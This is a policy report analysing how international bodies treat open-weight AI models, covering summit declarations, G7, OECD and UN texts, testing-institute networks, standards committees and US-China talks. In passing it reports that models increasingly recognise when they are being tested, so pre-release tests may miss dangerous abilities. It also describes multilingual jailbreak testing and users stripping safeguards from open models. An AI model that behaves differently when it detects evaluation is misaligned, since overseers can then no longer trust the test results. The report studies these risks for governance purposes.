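Allies share more with each other about security threats. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and industry confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. These obstacles do not come from differences between national laws.

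### Enforcement across borders

Legal differences do the most direct damage to enforcement. Suppose Germany made it a crime to publish a version of a capable model with its safeguards removed, and someone in a country without such a law uploaded one. German police could ask for help, but states commonly refuse to extradite people for acts that are legal under their own law, and many also refuse to search homes or seize computers in such cases. If both countries had the same offence, this objection would disappear.

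A shared rule would also make it easier for several governments to simultaneously order hosting platforms to remove a model. That would help most in the first hours after release, before many people had downloaded it.

### Objections to common rules

One argument for differing rules is that countries can learn from each other. New York and California, for example, set different deadlines for reporting critical incidents. In a few years, officials elsewhere can see which deadline produced more useful reports and copy it. This is a good argument for variety in reporting, audits and paperwork, where a failed experiment mainly affects the place that tried it. It is weaker for decisions to release dangerous models, because a country that releases one exposes everyone else to the result.

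Common rules could also fail in every state at once. If all five states in the earlier example relied on one test, they would all make the same decision, and the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 67% to 20%. But if the test missed a new kind of danger, all five would approve the model, and no state would have a different test that might catch it. Treaties are also slow to change, so a compute threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently in 2027.

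Too much caution also does harm. Bostrom and colleagues describe the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one party can block something useful. If five states each have an 80% chance of approving a beneficial model and all must consent, at least one blocks it 67% of the time. Requiring consensus would prevent nearly all dangerous releases, but also two-thirds of the good ones. A majority vote would avoid most errors of both kinds, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being outvoted on its own companies' models.

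Some people doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, makes that case against Bostrom and colleagues. They concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have often brought progress, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. But they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. So far, many open model releases have been useful and none is known to have caused a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about the effects of releasing models much more capable than today's.

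Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can push people into unsupervised use. If a country blocks open models and offers no good alternative, users may turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation. Gomes expects fewer people to do this if governments combine restrictions with subsidised access to monitored models, but would prefer to keep weights open and build checks into the chips that run the models.

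The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on technology they want, but not how many would seek out illegal model weights or whether the evasion would do more harm than the restriction prevented. A ban that stopped most casual misuse could be worthwhile even if determined users got around it.

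Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that ending American open releases would not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This is a strong objection to the United States restricting open releases alone. It also supports a common rule, because users would have less reason to switch to Chinese models if China restricted its developers in the same way.

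Openness may make cooperation easier. To test Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. A Chinese institute could do the same with an American open model. Both sides could confirm that they had the same file by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. Loke and Casper consider open models an unusually promising subject for American and Chinese cooperation because neither side has to trust the other's account of the model. The Singapore agenda also calls managing the risks of open models an "area of mutual interest".

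The advantage is limited because inspectors may miss hidden behaviours and usually get the file when everyone else does, which is too late to prevent its release. Earlier access requires the developer's cooperation, and even with that cooperation, the British and American tests of K3 were incomplete.

Rivalry may be a bigger obstacle to shared standards than differences in law. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official would have had little reason to treat the evaluation as neutral science, even if its numbers were all correct. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* proposes American testing standards that would cover hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and predicts that no Chinese model would come close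 to passing. China could accept a shared test for hijacking, but it would be unlikely to accept one that fails a model for agreeing with the Chinese government. Loke and Casper warn that both sides may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons.

Cooperation so far also suggests that rivalry matters more than differences in rules. Britain and the United States cooperate closely on testing despite having different rules, while the United States and China share much less even though both let developers publish very capable models. Two pairs of countries are too few to settle this, and rivalry and legal differences reinforce each other, as when one government writes a rule against the other's companies. But even if the United States and China adopted identical rules on open models, American testers would still have reasons not to share what they know about Chinese models with China.

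## What summits, the G7, the OECD and the UN have said about open models

The United States and China withhold much of what they know about AI threats from each other, but both have signed several international statements on AI. Governments have agreed on such statements at AI summits and at the United Nations. Smaller groups, such as the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have written others without China. Several of these texts favour open models, but governments have not agreed in any of them on when a developer should keep weights private.

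The texts also differ in how strongly they commit anyone to act. Some only mention open models, for example by recording that delegates argued about them. Others state a principle, such as that governments should invest in open models or that developers should test them before release. A text creates an obligation only if it legally requires a particular party to do something. The word "open" does not by itself show that a text is about open models, because diplomats also use it for markets, debates and data.

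### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which does not mention open models. The signatories agreed that developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems have a strong responsibility for safety. This applies equally to developers who publish weights. The signatories also accepted that national approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

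The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) briefly mentions "a debate about open-source models", which might pose particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency. Britain alone was responsible for the summary. The debate was one of several subjects that participants wanted to return to at later summits.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a joint statement. The United States signed but China did not, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, contains three government texts, none of which mentions open-source or open-weight models. But the ministers accepted a role in managing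 risks from "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models", which probably includes models that anyone can download.

The ministers also wanted to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". Their example was a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons. Judging a model without its mitigations suits open models because users can remove the safeguards. The ministers hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in Paris, but the statement from that summit contains no thresholds.

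Companies made more specific promises in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies that agreed to publish a safety framework, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, which all release open models. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. This condition on release applies to both open and closed models. The promise to secure model weights covers only unreleased ones, so publishing a model does not in itself break the commitments.

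The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. Meta, for example, said in its February 2025 framework that it would not release a model it judged high-risk and would stop developing one it judged a critical risk. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not among the first 16 signatories, although the UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

The commitments' definition of frontier AI also leaves a gap, because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, a developer whose open models always stay four months behind the best closed ones would never have to apply the commitments, however dangerous its models became. The Bletchley Declaration has similar wording but compares models with "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, that definition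 easily includes Kimi K3.

France and India chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives three principles for the summit's actions, one of which is "solutions - focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". This is the strongest endorsement of open models from any of the four summits. But the signatories did not define an open model, and they deferred to national frameworks, which left each country's rules unchanged. The statement covers only civil uses of AI.

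China was one of the 58 countries that signed the Paris summit's statement, while the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against excessive regulation, and five months later the White House encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan. Support for open models therefore does not seem to have been the reason for either refusal.

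Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, launched a platform at the summit to support public-interest AI, with openness as one of its aims. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists only states and two international bodies as signatories. The French list also includes companies and non-profits, among them Hugging Face, which has a stake in open models.

The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, and its declaration has the most signatories. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 countries and organisations, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia. The signatories write that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", can help people reuse and adapt AI in different sectors. They describe a possible benefit without recommending or promising anything. Their wording also refers to applications,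 which people can build on closed models too.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposed a clause that would commit signatories to open-weight models and responsible licensing. The final declaration of the India AI summit has no such clause, and Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future* notes that it contains no concrete commitments on open-source AI. The signatories only "take note" of a separate, voluntary charter on access to AI resources. Computer Weekly still described the recognition of open-source AI at the summit as unprecedented, which is probably true of the speeches and events around the declaration.

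### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to a regular scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. China is among them but the United States is not, although it took part in the first edition.

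The edition has a separate section on open-weight models. According to IISD's summary of the report, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace. An interim update, *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), found that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put the gap at a few months.

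Bengio and colleagues also write in the report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a test before release may miss a dangerous ability. This affects open models more than closed ones, because the developer of an open model cannot recall it once the ability is discovered.

The report also covers ways to limit the damage from an attack, such as having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences and having hospitals keep offline backups of their data. These measures apply whether the attacker used an open or a closed model, and they don't depend on the rules in the developer's country. However, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how effective they are against AI-related threats.

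The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps it keep the support of governments that disagree about regulation, and it gives those governments a common description of the risks. It also means that the report offers no guidance on when a model is too dangerous to publish. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may choose bad rules and one that waits may leave people unprotected.

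### The G7's code of conduct and the 2026 summit

The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the EU also takes part. On 30 October 2023 the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code after the city where its leaders met that May. China has no part in it. Participants at Bletchley expected the code to become a baseline for frontier developers, according to the British chair's summary.

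The code lists 11 actions and does not distinguish between open and closed models. Moonshot is free to follow it even though China is not a G7 member, and could carry out most of the actions for a model like K3. It could assess the risks before release, publish the model's abilities and limits, disclose its risk management policies, and protect personal data used in training. It could also fund safety research and help write technical standards.

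The code also asks developers to monitor models after deployment and to secure the weights. Moonshot could meet these requests only in part once K3 was public, as with the similar duties in the EU. It could still pay outsiders who report flaws, as the code suggests.

The code's action on watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated content, is similarly hard to carry out. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights became public in 2022, could turn off its watermark by deleting a line of code. The G7 code requires such marks only "where technically feasible", so a developer of an open model could reasonably argue that a lasting mark is not feasible, and neither the G7 nor anyone else has the power to reject that argument.

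Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework in which developers answer the same questions about how they apply the code. It publishes the answers, which makes companies' practices easier to compare. Reporting is voluntary, so a developer that does no safety testing can decline to take part. Tanner and colleagues write that the G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but that its leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the texts from their summit in Évian, France, the following month.

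France invited the heads of AI companies, including Meta and Mistral, to the Évian summit on 15–17 June. The AI discussions mainly covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents. Tanner and colleagues report no commitment on open models.

The leaders did agree to call for common rules to protect children online, including coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material, and wanted to move away from separate national regulations. All seven countries already treat child sexual abuse material as a serious crime, but they have no comparable agreement about which open models are too dangerous.

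### The OECD and the Council of Europe

The OECD, whose 38 members include the United States but not China, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The revised principles recommend that governments consider public investment in "open-source tools and open datasets" and encourage private investment in them. This recommendation favours openness but does not specifically address model weights.

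The revision also calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. This is difficult to reconcile with open weights, because no developer can do that for every copy of a published model. But the principle applies only "as appropriate", so it does not prohibit publishing weights. China has not endorsed this wording, but in 2019 it accepted the G20's AI principles, which drew on the OECD's original text.

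The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, looks at open models in more detail. It treats openness as a matter of degree and advises governments to weigh the benefits and risks that a release adds beyond those of closed models and existing technology. This is close to the marginal-risk approach that Bateman and colleagues proposed in 2024. The primer sets no threshold and is not binding.

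The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the EU, Britain and the United States, then under President Biden. China has not signed it.

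A country that ratifies the convention has to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. None of these obligations is specific to open models. The convention mainly covers public authorities and companies that act for them. Each country can choose how to deal with the risks from other private companies, and activities that protect national security are outside the convention's scope. A government could therefore ratify it and still let developers publish any model, as long as it dealt with the risks to people's rights in some other way.

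### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States proposed the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China proposed the second, on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each country supported the other's resolution, as Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. Neither resolution sets conditions for publishing weights.

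The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in September 2024, deals with open models more directly. In it, governments commit to develop and share "safe and secure open-source software, open data, open artificial intelligence models" and open standards that benefit society. They also want developing countries to have better access to open models. More countries have accepted this principle than any other on open models, but the compact is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

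In the compact, governments describe open models as "digital public goods" on the condition that they comply with applicable laws and "do no harm". Taken literally, "do no harm" would exclude any model that criminals have ever used. The compact contains no test for harm and names nobody to apply one, so a developer cannot use the phrase to decide whether to publish a model.

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies that the compact had called for, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution lists open-source software, open data and open AI models among the subjects for the Dialogue, along with the compatibility of countries' approaches to AI governance. Neither body covers military AI.

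The panel has 40 members, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members in February 2026. The panel's first report appeared shortly before the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Tanner and colleagues, the chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel also plans a shorter paper on how well governance measures work, which could cover rules on open models.

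The Geneva meeting was the first international AI forum for all 193 UN members. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU warned of a race to the bottom. None of the four main themes was specifically about open models, but delegates could raise the subject under safety or under access for poorer countries. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion whose participants found the talks useful but abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that.

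China also seems to be using UN events to promote shared testing. At a summit of the UN's telecommunications agency that same week, CAICT, the Chinese think tank that runs its own safety assessments, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. Open models would be the easiest to include in shared testing.

### Why governments praise openness but avoid release conditions

Most of these forums work by consensus, so one government can keep a clause out. Kerry and colleagues expect close allies to cooperate most deeply on AI and larger groups to find less common ground. Governments can easily agree to praise openness because doing so does not require any of them to change their laws. The United States and China both favour open models, and each has companies that publish them. A shared condition for releasing models would require them to agree on a test and on who applies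 it, and to accept the result when it went against one of their own companies.

The need for consensus with China cannot fully explain the absence of conditions specific to open models, because the Hiroshima code and the Seoul ministerial statement also contain none, and China did not help write either. G7 members had their own companies to protect. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act in November 2023, weeks after approving the Hiroshima code. The French company Mistral was lobbying against such rules at the time.

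Many poorer countries are more worried about being left without AI than about having too much of it. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. Open weights let a country adapt a model to its own languages without training one from scratch, so limits on publishing them can look like a way for richer countries to keep the technology to themselves.

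India's position as host in 2026 fits this pattern. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a survey by India's competition authority in which 76% of the country's start-ups said they built their AI applications on open-source technology. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "responsible openness of AI models" but did not explain what would make openness irresponsible.

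American opposition is the most direct obstacle to binding rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the Delhi summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. At home, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review of advanced models and expressly avoided mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note.

The United States signed the Delhi declaration, which recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security. A year earlier, it had refused to sign the Paris statement, which put more emphasis on global governance. So the Trump administration will sign international statements on AI if they leave regulation to each country. Its opposition to global governance explains why there are no binding rules better than it explains why governments haven't agreed on a voluntary principle, for example that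 developers should test open models with the safeguards removed before publishing them. The administration might resist even a voluntary principle, since its own voluntary review leaves out open models.

The table lists the main texts and meetings by date. "Silent" means that a text does not refer specifically to open models, though its general provisions may still apply to them.

| Text or meeting | Date | China | United States | What it contains on open models | Type |
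|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | No | Yes | Nothing specific | Silent |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Nothing, though the chair's summary records a debate | Silent |
| OECD AI principles, revised | May 2024 | No | Yes | Investment in "open-source tools" | Principle |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | No | Yes | Only "publicly available" frontier models | Silent |
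| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | One company | Several companies | No release above thresholds that each company sets, whether open or closed | Voluntary promise |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | No | Signed | Nothing specific | Obligations on AI generally |
| UN Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Develop and share "safe and secure" open models | Principle |
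| Paris statement | February 2025 | Yes | No | "Focusing on open AI models" | Principle |
| Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Benefits of "open-source AI applications" | Mention |
| G7 summit at Évian | June 2026 | No | Yes | No commitment reported | None reported |
| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | A subject for discussion in the founding resolution | Mention |

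## Bodies that could coordinate action on open models

International declarations leave the practical work to other bodies. Before a dangerous model spreads, someone has to test it, share the results with other governments and get the developer to delay release. Government testing institutes, standards committees, the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and a dialogue between the United States and China could each do part of this. How useful each would be for open models depends on whether the main producing countries take part and whether the body can test models, pass on sensitive findings and affect a release.

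### The network of testing institutes

UK AISI and CAISI belong to an international network of similar institutes that began work in November 2024. According to UK AISI, the other members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member. In February 2025, a group of Chinese research institutions, including CAICT, launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

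The International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year.

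UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's new focus as the science of evaluation. The members therefore study how to measure what a model can do, and leave release decisions to governments and developers. They also have national aims. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, writes that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement in the network's discussions.

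The network has run at least three joint tests. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

The next test, in February 2025, focused on languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the EU and five other countries took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

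The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and their performance also varied by type of harm. The institutes had trouble grading the answers because the AI model they used as a judge did not always agree with the people who checked its work. Literal translation also caused problems. For example, a prompt about tricking someone out of an American social security number may mean little to a Kenyan reader, so refusals in Kiswahili and English would not be comparable.

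In July 2025 the network published a test of agents, AI systems that plan a series of actions and use tools to carry them out. The test covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The institutes used both open and closed models and were more interested in how to test agents than in how the models scored.

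The participant lists for the language and agent tests include nine members but not the United States. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries, so the United States may have had some part in the tests. None of the three models in the first two exercises was Chinese.

### Why results differ, and how open weights help

Chance alone can make two institutes disagree. Suppose each gives the same model 100 different tasks of equal difficulty, and the model would solve 30% of such tasks in the long run. The standard error of the difference between their two scores is:

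√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.065

About one time in twenty, the scores will differ by more than roughly 13 percentage points, even though the model is identical. With 1,000 tasks each, that margin falls to about 4 points. A simulated attack on a whole company network takes so long that testers may manage only a few attempts, so chance affects results most in some of the tests that security officials care about most.

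Institutes also have to agree on how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One institute could report 10% and another 65%, and both would be right. The 65% figure is more relevant if an attacker can try again unnoticed, and the 10% figure if the first failure sets off an alarm.

Open weights remove some other sources of disagreement, because every institute can test the same unchanged file and can itself set how random the model's answers are.

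Secrecy may be the greatest advantage of testing open models. A tester who uses an API sends every question to the developer's computers. British officials would be reluctant to send sensitive questions about pathogens to a server in Beijing, as would Chinese officials to send theirs to California. Either side can run the other's open models offline, so nobody else learns what it asked.

A model's size limits which institutes can test it. At two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 needs 54 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes, so an institute would need at least 18 such chips just to hold the weights. A small institute could test a compressed copy, but compression can change a model's behaviour, so the institute's results might not match those of one that ran the full model.

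The network can therefore test Chinese open models without China's help, but it has no Chinese member to tell Moonshot or Z.ai what it finds. Some members can also share secrets more easily than others. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes, which doesn't include Kenya, Singapore or the EU. British and American testers are more likely to discuss a dangerous finding with each other first than to circulate it to all ten members.

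The network cannot stop a release, but the EU's AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe under the AI Act. The network's most direct way to influence open models is therefore for its other members to help develop a test that the office uses. A developer would find it harder to dismiss the result of such a test as one regulator's mistake.

### Standards committees

American and Chinese experts already work together in SC 42, a joint AI committee of two global standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An American organisation runs the committee's secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing in 2018.

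No ISO/IEC standard appears to set conditions for publishing weights. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, documenting decisions and correcting mistakes. Auditors can certify that a company follows these procedures, but they do not judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. Two certified developers could therefore make opposite decisions about releasing equally capable models.

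An ISO standard on open release would have one advantage over a summit declaration, which is that neither the United States nor China could block it alone. ISO committees look for consensus, but they can pass a draft if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. However, the standard would probably take about three years to write, and companies could ignore it unless a law or a large customer required it.

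In Europe a standard can have more legal force. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have a joint committee that writes standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the parts of the law it covers. Following the Code of Practice does not create this presumption. But the committee has concentrated on standards for high-risk systems, which have been late. Developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent standards, and the Commission has relied on the Code in the meantime.

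Standards for identifying models are closer to practical use. SPDX is a format for listing software components, and ISO and IEC adopted an early version in 2021. A version released in 2024 added fields for AI models and datasets. If suppliers filled them in honestly, a hospital could learn that its scheduling tool contained an altered copy of Qwen and check whether a newly discovered flaw affected the tool. The format would not help against criminals, who have no reason to label the models they use.

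The UN's telecommunications agency, whose members include both the United States and China, also works on benchmarks for AI models. Tanner and colleagues mention a workshop on these benchmarks in Geneva in July 2026. Like ISO and IEC, the agency can agree on a testing method, but it has no laboratory that could test a new model in the week of its release and no secure way to share the results.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

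China proposed a new global body for AI in 2025. On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced K3, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), ten African countries, twelve Asian countries, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia joined China as founders.

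The United States, Canada, Britain and every EU country stayed out. Cheung and Wang compare the organisation to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier to offer developing countries finance before Washington proposed an alternative. But Britain, Germany and France joined the bank as founding members despite American objections, so the new organisation starts with fewer rich countries than the bank did.

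Under the agreement, the members will follow the principles of the UN Charter and take a "people-centered approach". According to the Belt and Road Portal (2026), a Chinese government website, the organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims are too general to show a developer what to do before publishing a model.

Open source has a more prominent place. In *A view from DC*, an opinion column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) lists open-source collaboration among the purposes for which the 29 countries signed. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese action plan released at the same time covers "open ecosystems" and security governance. Cheung and Wang think that access to models will be the organisation's main benefit for members, just as loans are the bank's main benefit. They point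 out that developing countries already have this access, since anyone can download the weights.

That makes membership less valuable, because non-members can download K3 on the same day as members. China has promised members extra help with technology exports, but this help matters mainly for technology that is not already public.

Chinese scholars hope that open models will also spread Chinese standards and rules abroad. Zweifel-Keegan, writing from an American perspective, similarly argues that when countries fine-tune a model like K3 and build tools around it, they become more reliant on the standards and hardware that suit it. He compares this to earlier contests over standards for railways and electric current, which gave the winners a lasting advantage.

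The argument is more convincing for technology than for rules. If most developers in Jakarta write software for Qwen, Qwen's file formats and preferred chips become the easiest choice for the next project. Early open models from the Chinese companies 01.AI and DeepSeek borrowed heavily from the design of Meta's Llama, and DeepSeek and Moonshot let customers send requests in the format OpenAI introduced, but China did not adopt American policy as a result. An Indonesian ministry could likewise run Qwen and follow the EU's rules on risk assessment.

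Chinese practice could still influence Indonesian officials in less direct ways. If Chinese instructors teach them to test models with Chinese software, they may regard CAICT's tests as the normal ones. The organisation would be a natural place for such training.

It includes China, which makes most of the strongest open models, but not the United States or France. It does not appear to have its own laboratory, although Chinese institutes could test models for it. The 29 governments have such different alliances that they would find it difficult to share sensitive information, and American agencies would be unlikely to provide any. The members have no known power to delay a release, but together they are an important market for Chinese developers. If Brazil and Indonesia asked for a safety report with every new model, Alibaba would have a commercial reason to write one.

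### The dialogue between the United States and China

After the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue. Bessent's aim is hard to reconcile with open release, which makes a model available to any such group.

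By July both governments were considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to Quartz (2026), but neither seems to have presented its plans as part of a joint effort.

The first talks on AI took place in New York in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's Ministry of Commerce said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. Trade officials have their leaders' attention and can meet often, but they do not usually test models, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the talks.

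After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are short and almost the same. The two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "artificial intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions or excludes open models.

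Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

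On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be directly useful for open models. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's public summary also did not list testing among the subjects.

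EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without common criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves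 Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the meeting brought no new agreement on advanced technology. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue also met in November. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel could do about an open model

Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. This suits closed models better than open ones, because developers of open models often don't learn of misuse. If criminals used an altered Z.ai model to shut down part of an American port, Beijing would probably learn of the attack from the news. It is also unclear whether the altered copy would still count as China's model.

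The channel could be more useful for warnings from Washington to Beijing. Chinese experts expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, but until September Washington had no agreed way to warn Beijing about them. If American testers found that a closed model could design a working pathogen, they could tell Beijing that Chinese models might be able to do the same within months. They would have to describe the danger without explaining how to reproduce it.

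Other countries with victims cannot use the channel themselves. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June, according to EconoTimes. South Korea and Australia could ask Washington to raise a case with Beijing.

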